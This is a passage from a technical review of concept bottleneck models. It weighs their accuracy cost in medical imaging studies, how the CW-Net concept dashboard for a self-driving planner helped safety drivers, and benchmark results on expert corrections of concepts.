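*Radiologist-Guided Causal Concept Bottleneck Models for Chest X-Ray Interpretation*, by Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan (2026), reports a larger win. Their data were 40,083 X-rays with written reports. An image network predicts 11 findings, such as an enlarged heart, and the label predictor turns these into six labels, including pneumonia and cardiac failure. Unlike most label predictors, it reasons from diseases to findings. The probability of finding k, given a set of diseases, is

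P(cₖ = 1) = 1 − (1 − bₖ) × Π(1 − ηⱼₖ)

where ηⱼₖ is the chance that disease j causes the finding, bₖ is the chance that something else does, and the product covers the diseases present. Suppose pneumonia causes opacities with a probability of 0.6, cardiac failure does so with a probability of 0.3, and other causes do so with a probability of 0.1. A patient with both diseases then has opacities with a probability of 1 − 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.7, or about 0.75. The model compares how well every combination of diseases would explain the predicted findings, and a radiologist decided in advance which diseases can cause which findings.

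| Network | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Concepts, with the radiologist's links | 0.797 |
| Concepts, with links learned from data | 0.763 |
| Concepts, with a decision tree | 0.736 |
| Same type of image network without concepts | 0.683 |

The first three networks share one concept encoder, so the six-point difference between the first and third comes entirely from the label predictor. Some of the accuracy loss that seems due to using concepts may therefore occur because the label predictor combines them badly.

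The 11-point lead over the ordinary network is harder to interpret. Rafferty and colleagues used lists of phrases to extract both the findings and the diseases from the same reports. Some findings are almost equivalent to the disease label, such as "infection" for pneumonia or "unremarkable" for "no relevant finding". The concept models were trained on these findings but the baseline was not, so a fairer baseline would learn to predict the findings and the diseases in parallel. The test images also came from the same collection as the training images.

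*Interpretable polyp classification via end-to-end Concept Bottleneck Models with vision-language concept alignment* (Ji, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found no measurable loss of accuracy in classifying bowel polyps. The study inserted a layer of 62 concepts from clinical guidelines between an image network and its three possible answers. BiomedCLIP, a vision-language model for medicine, supplied the surrogate labels. The average F1 score was 95.20%, compared with 94.97% for the same network without the concept layer. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −2.6 to +3.1 points, so the study can't rule out a small loss.

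With 62 concepts for three classes, the layer hardly restricts the network. Setting any one concept to zero lowered the score by at most 0.8 points. Ji, Feng and colleagues compare this to how doctors weigh many features, but the drop would also be small if many concepts carried the same information about the class.

The test was easy to pass. All 508 images came from one hospital, and pictures of the same patient could appear in both the training and test sets. Images of one polyp type were originally 1280 × 720 pixels, and those of the other two types were 1920 × 1080. The researchers resized them all, but differences in sharpness may have remained and helped both networks identify the first type.

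For skin lesions, the effect on accuracy depends on the length of the explanation and the source of the images. On HAM10000, a collection of about 10,000 lesion images in seven classes, PS-CBM reached 83.4% accuracy and the linear probe 79.8%. With explanations of about five concepts, M-CBM was almost seven percentage points less accurate than its original network on a similar task. In Yuksekgonul and colleagues' test on a different set of lesions, the original network was also clearly more accurate.

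One cause of the lost accuracy is that the concepts are hard to detect. *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals* (2026) reports average scores of 0.82 and 0.85, where 0.5 is chance, for two networks that detect seven dermatological concepts. Errors in such estimates carry over to a label predictor that has no other input.

*Prototype-Based Multiple Instance Learning for Gigapixel Whole Slide Image Classification* (2025) reports accuracy comparable to that of leading models in diagnosing cancer from microscope slides. Its model uses concepts that a sparse autoencoder found in the slides.

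When a model is used at a different hospital, its explanations can lose more accuracy than its predictions. *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses* tested a network that bases its estimate of malignancy on the shape of a mass's margin. Its estimates were less accurate for 56 patients at Emory University than at Duke, where the original data came from, but two comparison models also did worse at Emory, and the confidence intervals overlapped. The network's classification of margins was clearly worse at every external site. One radiologist had labelled all the Duke images and several had labelled the others, so part of the decline may reflect disagreement about the labels.

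A high score on one collection is weak evidence of accuracy in practice. *Dual-Scale Hybrid Concept Bottleneck Network for Explainable 3D Lung Nodule Malignancy Classification* cites networks that predict a nodule's properties alongside its malignancy. They scored about 0.99 on LIDC-IDRI, the collection that supplied Tushar and colleagues' concept labels, but 0.92 on data from another institution. The malignancy labels in LIDC-IDRI are radiologists' ratings, which are probably easier to predict from visible properties than a confirmed diagnosis is.

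### When the cost is small

Strong features reduce the accuracy loss most consistently. The concept layer lowered ImageNet100 accuracy by 0.4 to 3.0 points with the Perception Encoder, depending on the vision-language model, and by 1.2 to 5.7 points with ResNet-50.

Accuracy also depends on the number of concepts. PS-CBM keeps only concepts whose CLIP scores pass a threshold. When Zhao and colleagues raised the threshold from 0.20 to 0.30, the average list shrank from 545 concepts to 145, and accuracy fell from 78.4% to 57.6%. The same threshold also determines which images count as showing a concept, so the shorter list may not be the only cause of the drop. They also found that giving each class one concept of its own improved accuracy sharply, while more than two made little further difference.

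A long list of relevant concepts can still be incomplete. The Places365 list was the most relevant of the three by Tapli and colleagues' measure with SAIL. Yet even with distillation, the concept model stayed 12 points below its linear probe, twice the gap on ImageNet100. A scene may depend on layout and atmosphere, which a list of objects and materials doesn't capture. Espinosa Zarlenga's bird network, with only 22 concepts and no side channel, was an extreme case of the same problem.

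These conditions partly conflict with the purpose of the concept layer. A longer list makes it easier to bypass the concepts, and a backbone that already separates the classes lets even random concepts score well. The accuracy loss is therefore most informative when the baseline has the same backbone, the explanations are short, the concept labels don't reveal the class, and the test images come from a different collection than the training images. None of the studies described here meets all four criteria. The M-CBM study comes closest, with losses of three to seven points, but its test and training images came from the same collections.

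## Whether the explanations help people in real use

A concept layer is of little use unless someone can act on its concepts, even if it doesn't reduce accuracy. The usual datasets make it hard to study whether people can. *Measuring What Matters* counted the datasets used in 123 papers on concept bottleneck models. The most common was the CUB bird collection, with 72 papers, followed by sets of animal photographs (22) and celebrity faces (21). Correcting a concept in any of these datasets has no clear practical purpose, because no one's decisions depend on details such as the shape of a bird's bill.

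Sawada and Nakamura judged C-SENN's driving concepts themselves, without a user study. A later network ran in a real car with a safety driver at the wheel.

### A concept layer inside a driving planner

In September 2026, Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues from MIT and the robotaxi company Motional presented the Concept-Wrapper Network (CW-Net) in *Nature*. CW-Net explains a planner, the part of a self-driving system that decides where the car should go next. Motional's planner is a neural network that summarizes the surroundings from camera and laser data and then chooses a trajectory.

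CW-Net keeps most of this planner and replaces the end of it:

1. The planner's own layers, which stay frozen, turn the scene x into features h(x).
2. A concept classifier, which is the concept encoder here, turns the features into concept values c(x), such as "approaching stopped vehicle" or "close to cyclist".
3. A new reward layer, which is the label predictor, uses these values to score the possible trajectories, and the car follows the best one.

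The classifier learned from 130 million labelled examples of driving scenes, according to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*. CW-Net's reward layer learned to copy the original planner's choices, including its mistakes, because a safety driver needs to know what this particular car is about to do. Most CBMs instead learn to give the correct answer.

A dashboard shows the concept values while the car drives. Tomov (2026), in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*, puts the difference in driving performance between CW-Net and leading planners at less than 1%. Tomov works at Motional and is one of the paper's senior authors. The team used an older, experimental planner with known gaps, so there were faults for the explanations to reveal. The explanations might be less useful with a planner that makes fewer mistakes.

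### What the driver learned on the track

On closed courses, the researchers studied three kinds of surprising behaviour. The car stopped near parked cars, braked for a vehicle that wasn't there, and stopped for a cyclist the planner had ignored. The last two show most clearly what the display added beyond watching the car.

In the second case, the car repeatedly stopped near a traffic cone, and the driver assumed that the cone was the reason. But the dashboard showed a high value for "approaching stopped vehicle", although there was no such vehicle. The car still stopped after the researchers took the cone away. Tomov attributes the phantom vehicle to the planner's past training data. Based on the first explanation, the driver would have wrongly predicted that the car would drive normally on a road without cones.

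In the third case, the car stopped every time it approached a cyclist, so the driver reasonably concluded that it was stopping because it had detected the cyclist. However, the value for "close to cyclist" stayed low. The driver became more careful around the cyclist, and later analysis showed that this was justified, because the planner had chosen trajectories that would have caused a collision and a separate emergency braking system had stopped the car each time.

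MIT News writes that the model wasn't properly configured to detect the cyclist. The Rundown's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars* reports more precisely that the car's perception system detected the cyclist, but that the experimental planner was not set up to use that information.

This is the best evidence so far that a concept explanation can be useful in practice. A passenger watching the car would have seen it stop safely several times and trusted it more each time, but the low concept value was a reason to trust it less before anything went wrong. The display gave the driver grounds for suspicion but did not show what had stopped the car, so engineers had to find the cause afterwards.

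### Whether other people learn the same

A few cases on a test track can't show how often explanations help, so the researchers also ran online studies. In one study in the preprint, 120 people rated how much they agreed with the driver's mistaken belief about the car. Average agreement was 3.37 among those who saw the explanations and 5.46 among those who did not.

The difference is large, but it partly follows from the design, because people who see a high value for "approaching stopped vehicle" on the screen will be less inclined to blame a cone. People who give up a wrong belief may also fail to find the right one or to brake in time.

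Predicting what the car will do next is a harder test. The Rundown describes two online studies in the published work, one with nine Motional experts and 30 other people, and the other with 99 participants who passed attention checks. The second study compared concept explanations with information about the car's speed and steering. Concepts improved people's predictions in both studies, including predictions of surprising events in the second.

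The comparison with speed and steering makes this result more convincing because it shows that the benefit didn't come simply from having something extra on the screen. But speed and steering only describe what the car is already doing. A stricter comparison would use another kind of explanation, such as a highlighted region of the road or a sentence from a language model.

The public-road recordings came from Las Vegas, with a person driving the car. The participants watched from home and faced no consequences for guessing wrong. The studies therefore measured understanding, and nobody has yet shown that CW-Net prevents crashes.

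### What "causally faithful" covers

The CW-Net paper describes its explanations as causally faithful because the concept values feed into the driving decision. For example, if the car stopped but would have continued with "approaching stopped vehicle" set to 0, that concept caused the stop.

Causal faithfulness is close to what earlier sections called relevance faithfulness. It doesn't depend on whether there is a vehicle ahead, so an explanation can be causally faithful and still have poor concept faithfulness. In the phantom vehicle example, the explanation was right about the network even though there was no vehicle on the road.

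CW-Net's concept classifications were often wrong. In the preprint, they had an F1 score of only 0.31, although the driving scores changed by under 1%. A classifier would get that F1 score if, for example, it found half of the true cases and about 22% of its detections were correct. The published paper's supplementary results also contain classification errors, according to The Rundown.

Leakage may be why a planner can drive well using such poor concepts. If so, the explanation would still be causally faithful in the team's sense, but the concept's name would mislead the driver.

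Weak concepts could still have helped, partly because a driver doesn't need every value to be correct in isolation. If a value rises each time the car nears a certain spot and the car then brakes, the driver can learn the pattern, even if a fixed threshold on that value would classify the concept badly.

The second reason applies to the cyclist. The planner did not use information about cyclists, so its features h(x) probably contained little that could help detect one. The concept failed because the planner lacked this information, and the driver needed to know that the planner lacked it. But the concept's value would also be low if the features did contain the cyclist and the classifier missed him. Because the F1 score is only 0.31, drivers would see many meaningless low values and might learn to ignore low values.

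The guarantee of causal faithfulness covers only the trajectory the planner chooses, a limit that public accounts tend not to make clear. Tomov writes that if the car brakes, a concept triggered it. The cyclist case contradicts this, because the car was braked by its emergency system, which CW-Net doesn't explain.

CW-Net's explanations are also limited because the concepts cause the decisions of a new reward layer that only imitates the original planner. Two networks can make nearly the same choices for different reasons, so a faithful explanation of the copy is only indirect evidence about the original. This limit matters little to a safety driver whose car runs CW-Net and is mainly a problem for an engineer who wants to repair the original planner.

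### When an explanation reassures wrongly

The explanation in the cyclist case reduced excessive trust, but an explanation could also make people trust a system more when they should trust it less. The dashboard shows concept values, and a concept with a high value may have little influence. If the display shows 0.9 for "close to cyclist" but the reward layer gives that concept almost no weight, the driver would think the car was allowing for the cyclist when it wasn't.

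Neither the cone example nor the cyclist example tests for misplaced trust, because in both cases the display conflicted with what the driver believed. To measure misplaced trust, researchers would have to include scenes in which the concepts look right but the planner is about to fail, then count how many drivers take over. Showing how much each concept contributed to the chosen trajectory would reduce the problem, but would give the driver more to read.

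### How much a person can take in

Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, found in experiments with people that explanations became much less useful with more than 32 concepts, while existing methods often used hundreds or thousands. This supports the efforts of Srivastava, De Santis and others to keep explanations to about five concepts. By this limit, almost every accurate model in the previous section has too many concepts for people to read the full list.

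Even 32 concepts are probably far too many in a moving car. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 28 metres in the two seconds it might take to glance at a screen and interpret it. According to The Rundown, the CW-Net team acknowledges on its project page that drivers needed time to interpret the probabilities and that a production display would have to avoid distracting them. Even without having to drive, the practitioners who edited concept lists for Yuksekgonul and colleagues needed about half a minute per task.

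CW-Net may therefore be more useful to test engineers than to passengers. An engineer can replay a recording, form a hypothesis about the cause and design the next test, as the team did when it removed the cone.

### Helping an expert decide

Drivers use CW-Net's concepts to anticipate what the car will do. In medicine, the more common proposal is for an expert to correct the concepts the network gets wrong, so that its final answer improves. Whether this works depends on the network, the concept list and the expert, and researchers can't separate the effects of the three using ordinary datasets. *Measuring What Matters* (June 2026) therefore uses artificial tasks in which the true rule is known.

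Its decision-support task is to sort pictures of fictional robots into two types, "Glorps" and "Drents", by body parts such as the shape of the head or feet. An expert can easily check whether a robot has a round head but can't easily tell its type. The score is the Gain over a black box:

Gain = accuracy of the concept model after corrections − accuracy of the black box

A concept model is worth using for this purpose only if the Gain is positive. The black box was correct about 88% of the time.

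The researchers tested a standard CBM, a concept embedding model, ProbCBM and an energy-based CBM. ProbCBM represents each concept as a probability distribution to allow for uncertainty. The energy-based CBM learns to detect concepts and predict the label together. The next table gives each network's accuracy with three kinds of concept list, before and after someone corrected all the uncertain concepts without error.

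| Network | Concepts of the true rule | Concepts seen in the training sample | Concepts written by a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBM | 84.5% → 92.0% | 77.6% → 85.7% | 72.7% → 64.1% |
| Concept embedding model | 84.2% → 89.2% | 85.8% → 87.6% | 85.3% → 85.2% |
| ProbCBM | 86.8% → 90.2% | 86.1% → 86.1% | 83.0% → 68.7% |
| Energy-based CBM | 87.3% → 91.0% | 74.0% → 84.3% | 84.5% → 70.5% |

With the true concepts, every network beat the black box after corrections, and the CBM had a Gain of more than four points. None beat it with the second list, which imitates what annotators would write down after seeing a limited sample. The robots have ten kinds of feet, five flat and five pointy, but the training sample contained only six. The list had those six instead of the general concept "pointy feet", so it couldn't describe the feet of 40% of the test robots. Even with every listed concept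 corrected, the CBM was right about only 77% of these robots, compared with 92% of the others.

The three newer designs let information from the image reach the answer outside the listed concepts, so they could in principle have made up for the missing foot shape. They failed for different reasons:

- The concept embedding model did encode the shape of unfamiliar feet. A probe trained on those robots recovered it with 99% accuracy. But a probe trained on familiar feet was only 30% to 90% accurate on unfamiliar ones, so a label predictor that had seen only familiar feet could not make good use of the information.
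- When someone corrects a concept in ProbCBM, a fixed vector for "present" or "absent" replaces the vector computed from the image. If the network can't detect the concept, it learns nearly identical vectors for both. The correction then removes information from the image and adds almost none.
- The energy-based CBM uses one encoding of the image for both the concepts and the label. Training it on an incomplete list made that encoding worse, and it was eight points more accurate when the researchers left out the concept training.

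On the third list, where designers automated the concepts, replacing the network's concept values with correct answers made the standard CBM, here a label-free one, almost nine points less accurate. To find out why, the researchers rounded each concept value to the network's own yes-or-no answer, so that 0.83 became 1 and 0.12 became 0. No concept switched between present and absent, but accuracy fell by a similar amount. The networks had relied on leakage in the exact values, which any correction erased. Accuracy fell in the same way on two real datasets.

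### When the expert makes mistakes

The corrections in the table are always right, whereas a radiologist would sometimes make mistakes. The benchmark also includes a simulated expert who is right about each concept 80% of the time, and a language model that labels concepts from the image with about the same overall accuracy. These results are for the standard CBM with the true rule's concepts. Its accuracy without corrections was 84.5%.

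| Who corrects | Up to 1 concept | Up to 3 concepts | All uncertain concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect corrector | 91.8% | 91.8% | 92.0% |
| Simulated expert | 88.6% | 86.6% | 86.0% |
| Language model | 83.9% | 83.5% | 83.6% |

The simulated expert helped most when it corrected only one concept. Further corrections made the result worse, probably because the expert was overruling the network on concepts the network detected well. With the ideal concept list and a reasonably good expert, the combination of expert and CBM was at best about as accurate as the black box alone, so the advantage of correctable concepts nearly disappeared.

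The language model did worse than the simulated expert because of its errors on one concept, "has knees". The network detected this concept no better than chance, and correcting it produced most of the benefit. The language model's answers on it were also no better than chance, whereas the simulated expert's were right about 80% of the time. Swapping the two sets of answers for "has knees" alone swapped the benefits as well.

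Real experts may make mistakes more like the language model's than the simulated expert's. People also make more mistakes on faint or ambiguous features, which are often hard for a network too. If a doctor and a network both have trouble detecting the same faint streaks in a mole, the doctor's correction adds little, even if she judges every other feature well. The benchmark can't show how often this happens, because no doctors took part.

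A third experiment tested rules that experts impose in advance. A clinician might require that a certain finding never count against a disease. The researchers required that "has knees" not count against one of the two robot types, although in the true rule it did. Training then set that concept's weight to zero. Before corrections, the constrained network was more accurate because it ignored a concept it couldn't detect. But correcting every concept raised its accuracy by only one or two points, compared with about eight for the unconstrained network, which ended up more accurate. A hospital that tested two such networks without a doctor correcting the concepts would therefore choose the one that is less accurate when a doctor does correct them.

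### Saving routine work

In the second use case, the model handles easy cases alone and refers uncertain ones to a person. The benchmark's task is to decide whether a completed Sudoku board is valid from an image of its printed and handwritten digits. Each of the 27 concepts is true if a particular row, column or block contains each digit from 1 to 9 exactly once. The board is valid only if all 27 are true.

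The model must be right on at least 99% of the boards it labels. If it is unsure about a board, it asks a person to check a few selected concepts, such as "row 5 is correct", and then tries again. The score is

WorkSaved = coverage − average share of concepts checked

where coverage is the share of boards the model ends up labelling. Suppose it labels 60 of 100 boards at once. A person checks three of the 27 concepts on each of the other 40, which lets the model label 20 more. Coverage is 80%, the checks cost 0.4 × 3/27, or 4.4%, and WorkSaved is 75.6%.

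The researchers used sharp images, with 50 pixels per cell, and blurry ones with 10.

| Network (WorkSaved) | Sharp: no checks | Sharp: up to 3 | Sharp: all | Blurry: no checks | Blurry: up to 3 | Blurry: all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black box | 2.6% | – | – | 4.3% | – | – |
| CBM | 79.8% | 81.9% | 74.5% | 58.8% | 66.6% | 66.6% |
| Concept embedding model | 72.5% | 80.5% | 86.1% | 36.4% | 41.6% | 53.4% |
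| ProbCBM | 79.5% | 80.3% | 80.5% | 39.6% | 40.5% | 26.5% |
| Energy-based CBM | 53.1% | 67.1% | 58.0% | 34.5% | 54.0% | 43.4% |

The black box was almost never confident enough to label a board, while every concept model labelled more than half of the sharp boards without help. *Measuring What Matters* suggests that this is because the concept models learn the row, column and block checks separately from the rule that combines them. But the concept models also had 27 concept labels for every training board and the black box had none, so the comparison partly measures the value of extra labels. The differences among the concept models are less certain. For example, results for the energy-based CBM had standard errors of 11 to 15 points.

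Checking more concepts did not always save more work. Three of the four networks still gave uncertain predictions for invalid boards that broke only a few rules, and 38% to 49% of the boards they referred to a person remained unresolved after that person had checked every concept. The concept embedding model gave more certain predictions for such boards and was the only one that clearly benefited from a full check.

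Small concept errors add up quickly. If each of the 27 concepts is wrong 1% of the time, independently of the others, about 24% of boards contain at least one error. At 3%, about 56% do. In the experiment, blurry images made each detector only a few points less accurate, but the CBM's WorkSaved without checks fell from 79.8% to 58.8%. The researchers expect the same pattern in document checking, where a tax or immigration form is complete only if every required section is.
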